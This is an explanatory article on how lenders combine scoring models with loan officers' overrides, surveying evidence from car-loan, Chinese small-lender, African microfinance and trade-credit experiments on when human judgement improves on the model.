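# Judging lending decisions made by a model and a loan officer together

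## How a model and a loan officer share a lending decision

Underwriting is the process by which a lender decides whether to make a loan and on what terms. For a long time, an employee called a loan officer met the borrower, read the file and decided. Many lenders now first run a statistical or machine-learning model, which uses data about the applicant to estimate risk and recommend a decision. A person may then accept the recommendation or override it. How the loans turn out depends on the model, the person, and how each affects the other. The *decision system* includes the model, the people who act on its recommendations, and the rules and incentives they work under.

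An applicant the bank turns down may lose a house or fail to make payroll, and one it accepts may still pay too much. *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026) explains that lenders sort customers into rating classes by their rank on risk and base interest rates and fees on the class. In the San Francisco Fed's *Overrides and Second-Review Process* (2003), Chris Aldridge of Fifth Third Bank said that subprime loans, which cost more because they are meant for riskier borrowers, made up over half of mortgage lending in mostly minority neighbourhoods. He cited studies by the US housing department and the mortgage buyer Fannie Mae in which up to half of such borrowers would have qualified for prime or near-prime loans.

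If a model understates the risk at a given score, the bank makes the same mistake with every applicant who has that score, whereas an officer with poor judgement does damage one file at a time. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank supervisor, warns its examiners that such a bank can end up with a large portfolio far riskier than it planned for, which can hurt its earnings, liquidity and capital. The warning appears in *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), the chapter on models in an FDIC manual whose text dates from March 2007.

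### From application to final terms

Suppose a café owner asks a bank for $40,000 over five years. The bank starts with *hard information*, meaning facts in a standard form that someone can check. Here, these are her income, her debts, the café's accounts, and her payment record at a credit bureau (a company that collects such records from lenders). A scoring model reduces all this to one number. To build a scorecard, the older kind of model, a developer compares past accounts that went well with past accounts that went badly and assigns points to the answers that distinguish them, such as years at the same address. The applicant's points add up to her score. The FDIC says the normal minimum sample for building a scorecard is 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applicants. Newer machine-learning models pick up more complicated patterns and usually produce a probability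 of default, but they also rank applicants by risk.

The bank then sets a cut-off, the score at which it stops lending. If a repaid loan earns the bank G and a default costs it L, lending to someone with default probability p is profitable on average when (1 − p)G > pL, or p < G/(G + L). If the café loan would earn $3,000 after funding and running costs, and a default would cost $27,000 after recoveries, the break-even probability is 3,000/30,000, or 10%. The model puts the café owner's default probability at 12%, so the bank would expect to lose $600 on her loan. In practice, lenders are less exact. They compare the revenue from a higher approval rate with the cost of the extra bad accounts, and often consider marketing and customer service too.

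The model's *recommendation* is to approve or decline the application, often with an amount, an interest rate and a term. Here the recommendation is to decline, but 12% is close to the cutoff, so the file goes to a loan officer. He visits the café and learns that the owner's missed payments date from a four-month road closure that emptied the street, and that the road has since reopened. This is *soft information*, which a lender picks up by talking to a borrower or knowing her, and which is difficult to codify. He approves a loan, though for $25,000 over three years and at a higher rate than usual.

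His approval is an *override*, a final decision by a person that departs from the model's recommendation. The underwriting chapter of the FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2024) distinguishes a *low-side override*, which approves an applicant the model would decline, as here, from a *high-side override*, which declines an applicant the model would approve, generally because something damaging has come to light. Low and high refer to the side of the cut-off on which the applicant's score falls, if a high score means a safe borrower. *Five Ways to Manage Exceptions and Overrides for Risk Mitigation*, from the compliance vendor Asurity, also counts setting a rate or fee that differs from the algorithm's as an override, so an officer who accepts an approval but adds a percentage point to the interest rate has made a high-side override.

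The final decision can go wrong in two ways, whoever makes it. A *bad approval* is a loan that the borrower defaults on. A *wrongful decline* is the refusal of an applicant who would have repaid. Credit papers disagree about which of these is a Type I error and which is a Type II, so the plain names are less ambiguous. A low-side override either prevents a wrongful decline or creates a bad approval, while a high-side override either prevents a bad approval or creates a wrongful decline. On the original café loan, a bad approval would cost the bank $27,000, and a wrongful decline would cost it $3,000 in profit, a loss it would never know about. The café owner might well consider the wrongful decline worse, although a default would hurt her too.

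### Who decides which cases

Lenders divide the work in several ways. In the simplest, software approves or declines the application and no one looks at the file. The lender sets score ranges for automatic approval and automatic refusal, and may add other rules, such as one about recent bankruptcy. The online mortgage lender Better says it makes decisions in as little as 45 seconds, with a median of two minutes and 24 seconds, according to WTOP's *No Broker, No Bank, No Problem*. Approval by a human underwriter can take up to 45 days, according to the same article.

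Other lenders automate only the clear cases and send applicants whose scores fall within a set band around the cut-off to a person. Some use two scores, often one from the application and one from the credit bureau. They approve applicants who pass both and reject those who fail both, and management can treat split results separately. The amount of work left for people varies widely. Bonadio's *Practical Applications of AI in Financial Institutions Part 1* relays VyStar Credit Union's claim that it can instantly approve over 60% of loans using AI, compared with about 30% with traditional digital lending.

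An officer who is referred only borderline applicants has a harder caseload than one who sees everybody, so comparing their default rates is a poor way to judge their skill. Referral also makes override rates hard to compare, because two banks could handle applications in the same way and report quite different rates. If the model refers a borderline file without a proposal, the officer has nothing to override. If the bank instead records every score below the cut-off as a decline, each approval the officer makes in that range counts as a low-side override.

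In a third arrangement, a person decides every case after seeing the model's recommendation. *CredWise* (Tiwari, 2026) describes an academic prototype of this arrangement. The prototype gives the reviewer a probability of default, the factors behind it and the relevant passages of lending policy.

Any arrangement that includes a loan officer may also let the officer change the terms. The officer can lend less, charge more, shorten the loan, or make a counteroffer, which is an offer of a different loan than the applicant asked for. Some lenders add a second review after a refusal. In 2003 Aldridge described one at Fifth Third, where a committee met weekly to review all the bank's denied mortgage applications from minority applicants.

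### What a test of the model reports

Lenders usually test the model by itself, on past loans whose outcomes they know. Among other things, they test how well it ranks borrowers by risk. The standard measure is the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen borrower who repaid as safer than a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted, with a tie counting as half. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and a ranking no better than chance has an AUC of 0.5. Credit analysts often quote the Gini coefficient instead, which is twice the AUC minus one and so gives the same information.

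A model is well *calibrated* if, among borrowers to whom it gives a 5% chance of default, about 5% do default. In an FDIC example of poor calibration, the chart that comes with a credit bureau's score implies that 1 in 20 customers at some score will go bad, but the bank finds that 5 in 20 do. The score may still rank borrowers well, but any price or cut-off that relies on the probability will be wrong. Examiners can also do a cruder check by calculating the delinquency rate in each score band and seeing whether it rises as the scores get worse.

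Tiwari trained a model on loans that the online lender Lending Club issued between 2007 and 2016 and tested it on 56,311 loans from 2018. The AUC was 0.71. He measured the accuracy of the probabilities with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment), where lower is better. Calibration cut the score from 0.216 to 0.127. This is only slightly better than the 0.133 that anyone could have scored without a model by giving every borrower a 15.75% probability of default, the actual rate in 2018. The default rate had been 23% a year earlier. When the rate changes that much, a model can still rank borrowers as well as before, but its probabilities can be far from the actual level of risk.

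A higher AUC does not guarantee better loans. Baranovski (2026), in *One Curve, Different Weights*, imagines ten applicants, five of whom will repay. Of the 25 possible pairs of a repayer and a defaulter, model A orders 20 correctly and model B orders 18, so their AUCs are 0.80 and 0.72. But the lender can fund only three loans, and A's top three applicants include a defaulter, while B's all repay. With the café lender's figures, B's loans would earn $9,000 and A's would lose $21,000. Model A ranks most accurately near the bottom of the list, where the lender makes no loans. Baranovski prefers to compare models under the lender's actual policy, subtracting the share of defaulters approved from the share of repayers approved. The result is 0.6 for B and 0.2 for A.

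His measure is an improvement, but it still assumes that the score determines the decision, and the officer who heard about the road closure did not go by the score. A test of the model alone contains no overrides and no changes to the amount or the rate, and it cannot show whether officers read the recommendation carefully or accept it without checking. Two banks could buy the same model, with the same AUC, and end up with very different loan books because their officers override it for different applicants. The bank's actual result is the *system value*, the outcome of all the final decisions, measured on a stated goal such as profit.

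The data behind these tests are also incomplete, because a bank finds out whether someone repays only if it lends to her. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) uses lending to illustrate this gap, which researchers call *selective labels*. For a declined applicant, repayment is a *counterfactual*, something that would have happened under a decision the bank did not take. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research in which tests on approved applicants gave systematically wrong estimates of how accurate and fair credit algorithms were for the whole pool. The gap also affects training. In a toy case in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), the model accepts only one type of applicant, and all of them turn out the same way. Retraining on them pushes the model to the extreme of its range, because the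 data contain no one else. Below the cut-off, the bank sees repayment only from people approved through an officer's override, like the café owner, so the default rate in that band reflects the officer's judgment as much as the score. The missing outcomes can be estimated, but all the methods rest on assumptions.

### Generative tools in the credit file

Scoring models are still changing. In January 2026, Fannie Mae added machine learning to Desktop Underwriter, its automated underwriting software. Lenders use generative AI, which writes text, at a different point in the workflow, mainly to summarise the borrower's papers and draft the credit memo, which makes the case for a loan to whoever has to approve it. It therefore affects what a banker knows about the borrower before he has read the accounts himself.

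The uses of AI that named people describe are modest. Brian Grzebin, who runs mortgage banking at Univest Bank and Trust, said in an article carried by WTOP that his bank uses AI to help piece together complex tax returns, and that a human makes the decision. In July 2026, an adviser at the accounting firm Baker Tilly described routine work on loan files in Thomson Reuters' *Banks are using AI to review loans*, such as refreshing a borrower's credit score or updating a property's value. He was discussing estimates of losses on existing loans, not approvals.

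Surveys provide limited evidence of how widely AI is used in lending decisions. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that 75% of firms used AI and that foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most generative tools, accounted for 17% of uses, but these figures cover all of finance. In 2026, the Bank of England's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* described adoption moving into credit risk assessment, but that passage gave no figure for it. An older survey, in McKinsey's *Banking on gen AI in the credit business*, did ask about credit. It found that 27% of banks were piloting tools that pull information together for credit decisions and none had fully deployed one, but these figures are too old to show current use.

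Most of the evidence on using AI to write credit memos comes from companies with something to sell. S&P Global's *A Bank Uses AI Backed by Trusted Data* (2026) describes an unnamed "European-based international bank" that produces memos with AI. Evalueserve's *Global Bank Uses AI Agents to Automate Credit Memo Creation* describes AI agents that draft memos for another unnamed client, whose memos run to 50 or 60 pages. FF News' *Vine Introduces AI Assistant to Strengthen Speed and Accuracy* (2026) reports the launch of an assistant that Vine says can summarise financial statements, compare a loan with bank policy and prepare the memo. It is plausible that banks draft memos this way, but outsiders cannot check claims about anonymous clients, and writing memos faster may or may not lead to better loans.

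A tool can also become part of the decision without anyone choosing to put it there. Legal 500's *What AI Underwriting Means For Corporate Lenders* (2026), a legal commentary that names no bank, describes how this could happen. A bank buys software for "spreading", which means copying a company's accounts into a standard template. The software starts to flag covenants (promises in the loan contract, such as keeping debt below some level) that the borrower may soon break. Then it drafts passages of the memo, and before long its output influences the bank's risk ratings, but the bank hasn't updated its credit policy or the list of models it validates. An AUC can't measure the quality of these drafts, because it measures how well a model ranks borrowers and a memo doesn't rank anyone. If the draft left out the road closure, the café owner could lose her loan without any change in the scoring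 model's test results. The model-risk guidance that US bank supervisors issued in April 2026 excludes generative AI, although other supervisory expectations still apply.

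## The case for letting the model decide

The officer who approved the café loan had a good reason for it, but supporters of letting the model decide would ask how often such reasons turn out to be right. The bank breaks even on the loan the applicant first asked for if the risk of default is 10%, so low-side overrides on loans like hers make money only if more than nine in ten borrowers repay. The officer needs only a little skill to pick out a group that safe among applicants the model puts at a 12% risk of default, but a lot among those it puts at 25%.

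On this view, the model uses hard information better than a loan officer does. It gives identical applications the same score, whatever the day or time. An officer can be tired, or wary because the last restaurant he lent to went bust, and he can keep only a few facts in mind at once. He may also have a sales target to meet or a friend to help. Economists call this an *agency problem*, meaning that his interests differ from the lender's. If he can override the model whenever he likes, his inconsistency, bias and private motives can affect the decision again. A lender should therefore allow overrides only rarely, and only for facts that someone else can check, such as a debt that the credit bureau still lists although the borrower has paid it off.

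### Clinicians, formulas and early mortgage software

The argument began in psychology. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared how well trained clinicians and simple formulas predicted people's behaviour. He found about 20 studies comparing the two, and in all but one the formula did at least roughly as well as the clinicians. By 1989, when Meehl reviewed the evidence again with Robyn Dawes and David Faust, there were nearly 100 studies, and the result was much the same. Dawes had also shown that even adding up a few relevant facts with equal weights often beat expert judgement. One reason is that a formula applies the same weights every time.

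Meehl knew that a formula could miss something important. If it predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, and you learn that he has just broken his leg, you should ignore the formula. The café's road closure is a fact of this kind. But Dawes, Faust and Meehl reported that clinicians who were free to depart from a formula found such exceptions too often, and their wrong corrections outnumbered their right ones. This finding is probably the closest source of the claim that overrides should be rare.

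Liu (2020), in *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, places research on loan officers in this tradition. But Liu also notes that stock analysts generally forecast annual earnings better than statistical models that extrapolated from past earnings, though not for small, young firms or over long horizons. The analysts could use information that those models lacked. Meehl's result is most convincing when people and models have the same information.

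Mortgage lenders took up the idea on a large scale in the 1990s, when Freddie Mac, which buys mortgages from lenders, introduced automated underwriting software called Loan Prospector. In a 2002 paper, Gates, Perry and Zorn compared the software with manual underwriters on past loans. They found that it predicted default more accurately, which allowed more approvals, especially among groups that lenders had served badly. Automation therefore seemed to reduce wrongful declines without increasing bad approvals. However, Zorn worked for Freddie Mac, and a comparison on past loans is weaker evidence than an experiment.

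### The car-loan experiment

The best evidence for this view comes from car loans. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) studied a US lender, one of the ten largest in the business, that bid against other lenders for loans from more than 4,000 dealerships. In 2013 the lender introduced an automated underwriter alongside its human ones and randomly assigned applications between them, giving each a 50% chance of going to the machine. When Jansen and colleagues presented the study in July 2021, they counted about 2 million applications, which had led to about 140,000 loans. Because assignment was random, neither the machine nor the human underwriters got an easier caseload, so a difference in results should reflect how they worked.

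The machine was fairly simple, closer to an old-fashioned scorecard than to modern machine learning. It put the risk factors into an equation whose weights came from a regression on default. Jansen and colleagues explain in their online appendix that human underwriters used the lender's guidelines to place each loan in a risk tier, and quoted every borrower in a tier the same rate.

According to the published version of *Rise of the Machines*, the machine's loans made 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate, both in relative terms. In the 2021 figures, the human underwriters' loans earned 26.4% on the money lent, and the machine's earned 2.7 percentage points more. About 23.5% of the human underwriters' loans defaulted, compared with about 22% of the machine's. Borrowers paid nearly 19% a year in interest on average, and the rate was 0.44 percentage points higher on the machine's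 loans than on the humans'. Some of the extra profit therefore came from higher interest. But higher rates make loans harder to repay, and the machine's borrowers still defaulted less often, so it probably chose safer borrowers as well.

Most of the loans had not reached the end of their term when the data ended, so Jansen and colleagues estimated the remaining profit with a default model trained on more than 15 years of earlier loans. The result does not depend on using one model to evaluate another. For the roughly 18,900 loans whose full term had passed, no estimates were needed, and the machine still led by 2.5 points in profit and 1.7 points in defaults.

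Part of the gap seems to come from how the lender paid its employees. According to slides by Indarte (2021), an economist who discussed *Rise of the Machines* at a conference, underwriters earned an average of $41 per contract plus quarterly pay that depended on how their loans performed. A bid with a lower interest rate is more likely to win the contract, but for high-risk borrowers the lender required an exception and a higher rate if the loan came to more than 125% of the car's value. An underwriter who wanted to win a high-risk borrower's contract therefore had a reason to bring the loan in just under 125%.

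Human underwriters did fund unusually many loans just under the line, to riskier borrowers and at lower rates, which followed the lender's rule but defeated its purpose. In that range, the machine's advantage in profit grew to 7.5 points, and its default rate after three years was about 8 points lower than the humans'.

The other proposed cause is complexity. Jansen and colleagues measured a loan's complexity by how far off a forecast of its default was likely to be. People and the machine performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans, but people fell behind as loans became riskier and more complex. The machine's lead in profit was 4.1 points in the quarter of loans with the lowest credit scores and about 1.9 points in the quarter with the highest. If other lenders' staff have the same weakness, the common practice of automating the clear cases and sending the rest to people may give people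 the work they do worst. The experiment doesn't settle this, because a loan with a borderline score isn't necessarily complex.

Indarte doubted that the two causes were separate, because complex loans might also be easier to manipulate. One suggested check was whether complex loans bunched more heavily under the 125% line. The answer would matter to a lender because the lender could fix a pay problem by changing how it pays underwriters, without replacing them, whereas a limit on how much information people can take in is harder to fix.

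The study also lacks data on the characteristics of rejected applicants, which would have helped to confirm that people and the machine received similar applications. Its borrowers wanted car loans, for which a visit or a long conversation may add little. Indarte asked whether an algorithm would do worse in small-business lending, where soft information could matter more. A model trained on data from ordinary years may also predict poorly when many borrowers lose their income at once.

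### What officers do with the facts in front of them

Liu's study partly answers the question about small businesses. It covers more than 30,000 loans that a large Chinese lender made between 2011 and 2015. The loans averaged about $8,000, and all borrowers paid roughly the same rate, 24% to 25% a year, so once an officer had approved someone, the main decision was how much to lend. The lender had no scoring model at the time. It assigned applicants to officers at random, and the officers did not look for customers. Their bonuses and promotions depended on the revenue from their loans. They had less opportunity than the car underwriters to game a rule, although Liu could not be certain what they were trying to maximise.

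Liu trained a machine-learning model to predict repayment from the 70 recorded facts that officers could see. No one used the model to make loans, so Liu estimated what would have happened if the lender had redistributed the same loan amounts among the same borrowers. For each month, the procedure ranked borrowers by predicted risk and assigned the largest loan to the safest borrower, the next largest to the next safest, and so on. It never gave anyone more than they had requested. If officers had lent $12,000 to a shop with high predicted risk and $4,000 to one with low predicted risk, the procedure would swap the amounts.

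On loans that Liu had kept out of the training data, the officers earned a profit of 15.6%. The reordered loans would have earned an estimated 21.5%, or 38% more. A trial in which the model set the size of real loans would be more convincing, since some borrowers might have turned down a smaller amount. The estimate also covers only people whom the officers had approved, because the lender never learned whether the others would have repaid. It shows that the model was better at deciding how much each borrower should get, but not whether it would have been better at deciding whom to refuse.

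The type of model mattered too. When Liu used an ordinary linear regression, which adds up the weighted facts much as a scorecard does, the estimated profit was only 13.5%, less than the officers earned. Dawes's simple formulas would have been at a disadvantage here. The officers had phone calls and photographs of the business as well as the recorded facts, and the linear model could not account for combinations of facts, such as education mattering more in one industry than in another. Letting the model decide is therefore good advice only when the model has outperformed the lender's own staff on the lender's own loans.

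To see where the officers went wrong, Liu built a second set of models that imitated each officer's use of the recorded facts. Splitting categories such as industry into separate yes-or-no items gave 205 facts on each borrower. The repayment model used 147 of them, while individual officers used between 25 and 56 and mostly just added them up. Officers also overreacted to alarming figures, such as a steep fall in cash flow, by cutting these borrowers' loans more than the risk justified. Such figures did indicate higher risk, since 28.1% of borrowers who defaulted had at least one, compared with 15.8% of those who did not.

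The officers also differed from one another. They were randomly assigned similar borrowers, but some lent more on average than others, so the size of an applicant's loan depended partly on which officer handled it. Liu sorted borrowers into ten equal groups by the model's prediction, and again by the officers' apparent opinion. For 22% of borrowers, the two rankings were more than five groups apart.

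Officers who had handled more applications showed no less bias, and if anything showed more. The model's advantage does not come only from having seen more loans. Liu retrained it month by month, using only loans that the lender had already made, and it overtook the officers in the sixth month. It still did better than the officers when Liu trained a separate version on each officer's own past loans.

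### Scoring in half the branches

A model that judges loans only as well as people do can still be worth using if it costs less. Gietzen (2017), in *Credit Scoring vs. Expert Judgment*, tested this at an African bank that made small business loans, typically of about $600 at interest rates above 60% a year. In the usual process, an officer visited the business, drew up rough accounts with the owner and took the case to a credit committee. The visits cost almost as much for a tiny loan as for a large one. From May to August 2015, half of the bank's 28 branches, chosen at random, instead used a credit score from the applicant's credit bureau record. The system recommended accepting about 65% of applications and rejecting about 15%. The remaining 20% went through the usual process.

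Branches with the score rejected 6 percentage points more applications than the others. When the bank introduced the score everywhere in September, the other branches' rejection rate rose to the same level, so the score probably caused the difference. Gietzen found no statistically significant rise in the share of borrowers who at some point fell more than 30 days behind on payments.

The experiment did not show that late payment stayed the same. The estimated effect was a rise of 3.2 points, and with only 28 branches the margin of error runs from a fall of about 3 points to a rise of about 9. Gietzen nevertheless assumes no change when calculating the bank's profit. Gietzen also cautiously assumes that scoring saved only 10% of operating expenses. On that basis, scoring paid for itself on loans of just under $100 and up, except for the largest loans, where the profit lost by rejecting more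 people outweighed the savings. Fewer than 5% of applications were for more than $3,000, so the bank as a whole still came out ahead in this calculation.

At the branches with the score, staff could override the system if management signed off, and they granted 63% of the loans that it recommended rejecting. Supporters of the model would allow some of these overrides, such as those where the records showed an old loan as unpaid and the officer confirmed that the borrower had repaid it. Other officers overrode the system because they did not trust the computer, or because their pay depended partly on lending volume and they worried about lending too little.

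Loans that staff granted after the model recommended rejection were 5.4 percentage points more likely to fall behind than loans the model had recommended. This favours the model, but less than it seems to, because the overrides went to applicants who were riskier to begin with, and a riskier loan can still be profitable at an interest rate of 60%. To judge an override, the bank would have to compare making the loan with making no loan.

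The extra rejections did not clearly remove the worst risks. Gietzen worked out what the system would have recommended before the bank introduced the score anywhere, and did the same during the experiment for the branches without it. Staff in those branches, who could not see the recommendation, rejected only 11% of the applicants whom the system would have rejected, compared with 37% in the branches that used the score. Among the applicants in this group who still received loans, about 27% fell behind in both sets of branches. If staff had used the score to reject the worst risks, that share should have been lower in the branches that had it. Gietzen concludes that many of the additional applicants rejected would have repaid.

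### Why a contest does not settle the matter

The main objection to the case for the model is that most of this evidence compares a model with a person, while a lender that allows overrides uses both. The car lender sent each application either to a person or to the machine, so its experiment did not test a person reviewing the machine's decision. Liu's officers had no recommendation to consult. These studies show that a lender choosing between a model and an officer should often choose the model, but they don't show whether it should let an officer correct the model.

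Suppose a model gets 20 out of 100 applications wrong, an officer working alone gets 30 wrong, and 10 of those applications are ones they both get wrong. Then the officer would have avoided 10 of the model's mistakes, and the model would have avoided 20 of the officer's. If they work together, there will be 30 mistakes if the officer overrides the model at every disagreement, 20 if the officer never overrides it, and 10 if the officer overrides it only in the 10 cases where only the model is wrong. Comparing the model with the officer working alone gives the same result, 20 mistakes against 30, in all three situations.

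No officer will pick out exactly the right ten, but an officer who knows something that the model doesn't may pick better than chance. Liu's own results suggest that officers do have useful soft information, because the part of their decisions that the recorded facts could not explain still helped to predict repayment. Liu also trained the model on loans from the officers who seemed best at gathering soft information, and estimated that this version would outperform both the officers and the original model.

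Seeing a recommendation also changes what people do. The African bank's staff became about three times as likely to reject an applicant once the system advised rejection. They also rejected more of the applicants it recommended approving, 5.4% compared with 2.6% at the branches without the score. Nobody could have predicted this from the decisions staff made without the score. Pay also affects how officers respond to advice. *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, a field study of small-business lending, reports that judging officers on both the quantity and quality of their loans reduced agency problems but worsened algorithm aversion, the tendency of people to discount a machine's advice even when it is better than their own judgment.

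Supporters of the model can accept all this and still want few overrides. Someone who can improve on the model's decisions in ten cases can also make them worse in 20, and the 1989 review suggests that experts tend to intervene too often. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) includes an interview about a lending experiment in which people did improve outcomes, but only when they acted on identifiable signals rather than intuition. The gains came from particular corrections in contested cases, and the lender became neither stricter nor more lenient overall. To find out whether its own officers could do the same, a lender would have to show them the model's recommendations and then randomly choose which of their overrides took effect.

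## The case for the loan officer's judgement

A bank that never allowed overrides would have turned the café owner down, because the road closure wasn't in its data. Defenders of the loan officer think cases like hers are common, especially among small businesses. They also point out that an officer can notice when an applicant or the economy has become unlike what the model was trained on, and can consider more than the risk of default. A scoring model usually predicts whether someone will repay one loan, while the bank may also want the café's deposits, or to lend to it again when it opens a second branch.

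### What a lender learns from a relationship

Borrowers usually know more than lenders about whether they will repay. Asking them helps little, because a risky borrower has every reason to give the same answer as a safe one. A lender can treat all borrowers alike, which means overcharging or refusing some good ones, or it can try to tell them apart by investigating applicants before it lends and monitoring them afterwards. When a lender does this over repeated dealings with the same customer, economists call it *relationship lending*.

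Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) write in *Machine + Man* that the information a lender gains in this way goes beyond public sources, takes costly effort to collect, and is often known only to the lender and the borrower. Privacy helps the lender recover the cost, because a rival bank that could read the officer's notes on the café could offer the owner a slightly lower rate without visiting anyone. Privacy can also work against the owner. Banks that haven't seen the notes may be wary of lending to her, and her own bank may charge her more because it knows this. Relationships should matter most for *opaque* borrowers, about whom outsiders can find out little, such as a café that doesn't publish audited accounts as a listed company does.

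The economist Jeremy Stein argued in 2002 that loan officers have more reason to gather soft information when they have the authority to act on it. An officer can't easily prove such information to a distant head office. If head office makes the decision, his visit to the café may be a waste of time, so he will visit fewer cafés. A strict limit on overrides could therefore block some good ones and also lead officers to gradually stop looking for the facts that justify them. Allowing overrides only for facts that someone else can check, as supporters of the model propose, would exclude much of what a good officer knows.

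However, Costello and colleagues point out that software can also process soft information if it is public. A model could use online reviews of the café, for example, but not a supplier's remark to the officer over the phone. The officer's advantage is safest where his information is private, and it shrinks as more of a business's activity moves online.

Some of what looks like judgement may also be routine. *Managers versus Machines* (2022) concerns commercial loans that received a preliminary risk rating from a scorecard and a final one from a manager, sometimes several grades away. An algorithm could predict the manager's rating with more than 95% accuracy. But someone first had to assess some of its inputs, such as how well the borrower's management ran the firm. The accuracy figure also measures agreement with the manager rather than success in predicting default.

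### An early estimate in dollars

In *Should credit checks be automated?*, James Wang summarises his 2014 attempt to measure what loan officers are worth. He studied about 32,000 borrowers at a Chinese lender that made unsecured loans to households and small businesses between 2010 and 2013. The lender assigned applications to officers at random. The interest rate and length of the loan were already fixed. The officer read the whole file, including the credit score, references, notes and photographs, and then chose how much to lend.

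Wang compared the officers' profits with those of an algorithm that set loan sizes from hard information alone. The average officer earned the lender just over $35 more per loan than the algorithm would have, and was paid about $11 per loan. Some officers lost money by this measure. Because the officers could see the credit score, the estimate measures what they add to scoring, not whether they could replace it.

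Wang gave the algorithm an unfair advantage by fitting it to the repayments borrowers later made, which no real lender could know in advance. He concluded that a better algorithm would probably not beat the officers either, but this doesn't follow, because hindsight helps an algorithm choose the best weights for the kind of rule it uses. A more flexible rule could still do better, as Liu's machine-learning model did at a similar Chinese lender. Wang's $35 is therefore the officers' advantage over one particular algorithm, and they might have a smaller advantage, or none, over a newer one.

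### A slider for half the lenders

The most direct test of the case for the officer's judgement comes from trade credit, in which a supplier delivers goods and lets the customer pay later. Suppliers may be especially well informed lenders, because they see a customer's orders and talk to its staff. Their loans typically carry no interest, so the main decision is how much credit to allow.

Costello and colleagues ran their experiment on Credit2B, a platform that collects payment records from suppliers every month. A neural network, a type of machine-learning model, uses these and other data to estimate how likely each customer is to pay on time, and the platform turns the estimate into a score from 0 to 100. The platform bases the credit line it would recommend for a perfect score on the volume of trade, and recommends less as the score falls.

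Many suppliers required their staff to attach this recommendation when they approved credit. Some staff had to follow it strictly, while others could depart from it within limits or with a senior manager's approval. Only 14% of the suppliers surveyed before the experiment replied, and they rated the scores 7.2 out of 10 on average. One supplier wrote that the scores were excellent for well-established companies but fell short for certain others, whose staff the supplier had come to know.

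At the end of November 2018, the platform gave a random half of 428 suppliers a slider on each customer's page. The slider started at the recommended credit line, and the supplier could move it up or down to reflect private information. Moving it changed the credit report, so an employee could lend a different amount and still have the required paperwork. The other half saw only the recommendation. The experiment covered nearly 500,000 customers, and the suppliers didn't know they were in it.

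The platform did not save the slider's movements, so Costello and colleagues inferred its use from the gap between the recommended line and the amount the customer owed. Before the experiment, this gap averaged about 51% of the recommended line in both groups. It then grew by about 18 percentage points more among suppliers with the slider. Their total lending did not detectably change. They mostly moved credit between customers, making many small cuts and fewer, larger increases. Some of the credit moved from the safest customers to ones with lower scores.

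The suppliers' results improved after these changes. If the changes had reflected only favouritism or guesswork, results should have been no better than before, and probably worse. Costello and colleagues recorded how each supplier had divided its credit in December and followed those customers' payments through January and February. Late payment fell more at suppliers with the slider, by 13% according to the draft, and their customers became less likely to end up with a collection agency. Their customers' average credit score, weighted by how much each had borrowed, also rose by 2.8 points more on a 100-point scale. The score came from Experian, a credit bureau that doesn't use Credit2B's lending data, so the suppliers' changes to credit lines could not have raised it automatically.

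The improvement came mainly from private companies with no account on Facebook, LinkedIn or Twitter. Among these very opaque borrowers, the gain in the Experian score was 3.9 points. For listed companies, and for private companies with social media accounts, Costello and colleagues found that the slider gave no clear advantage on late payment or the Experian score. This fits the idea that officers are most useful when outsiders can find little information about a borrower. It would also mean that a small private company is no longer necessarily hard for a model to assess.

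The suppliers' files give some idea of what they knew. In the previous year, the suppliers had written a comment about 17.9% of the customers for whom they later departed most from the recommendation, compared with 6.2% of the others. One comment reads, "Heard rumor that they lost their largest customer." In another file, a customer's employee admits that the firm sometimes asks him to delay cashing his pay cheque, but promises that it will pay the supplier, who had been generous with credit from the start. A model would probably count the cash shortage against the firm, while a supplier might also give weight to the promise.

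### Risk in exchange for sales

Results were worse for customers with many suppliers, where lenders were likely to be competing for the customer's business. Among these customers, suppliers with the slider saw more late payment and more loans go to collection than the control group. The customers' Credit2B scores also fell by 1.2 points relative to the control group. Their Experian scores fell less, and that fall could have been due to chance.

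Costello and colleagues suggest that suppliers knowingly accepted this risk to win business. The model recommended credit lines to limit risk, but the suppliers also wanted sales. Total orders rose by 68% more at suppliers with the slider, according to the draft, but that estimate is on a logarithmic scale and means that orders nearly doubled relative to other suppliers. The margin of error is very wide, from about 4% to more than 270%. If the explanation is right, judging these suppliers by late payments alone would count a deliberate business decision as an error.

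But the order figures cover each supplier as a whole, so they can't show that the extra orders came from the customers whose credit got worse. Costello and colleagues could not see how the suppliers paid their staff. An employee on commission might take the same risks to increase his own pay, which would be an agency problem. Deciding between the two explanations would require knowing the supplier's profit on each customer after unpaid bills.

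### How far the slider result goes

Suppliers without the slider already departed from the recommendation by half its value on average. The experiment therefore compares more discretion with less, and doesn't show how the model would have done alone. It followed payments for only two months, on short loans without interest, so a bank making a five-year loan can't assume its officers would do as well.

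Costello and colleagues acknowledge these limits and several others. They did not register their analysis plan in advance, and they chose which groups of borrowers to compare after the experiment, which makes chance findings more likely. They argue that they based the choice on earlier theory, and a machine-learning search for the groups in which the slider changed lending most also identified private companies with little social media presence and several suppliers. They could not observe whether suppliers with the slider began to watch their customers more closely. Costello also served on the platform's advisory board and presented the slider to its clients. Random assignment limits how much this could have affected the result, but an independent replication would be valuable.

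Sutherland (2020), in *Technology is changing lending*, doubts that the suppliers were acting on soft information. If they were, they should have departed from the model most for customers they had known for years, but the gap between loan and recommendation grew by 23 points for newer customers and only 9 for older ones. Costello and colleagues reply that suppliers investigate new customers thoroughly, while the model has little payment history for them. Sutherland also considers whether the slider may simply have drawn attention to credit lines (salience). Suppliers who received it also got an email, a webinar and a banner about it, which might have led them to review their accounts more carefully. In that case, the benefit would still come from human effort, but a reminder might have produced it without any new power to override the model.

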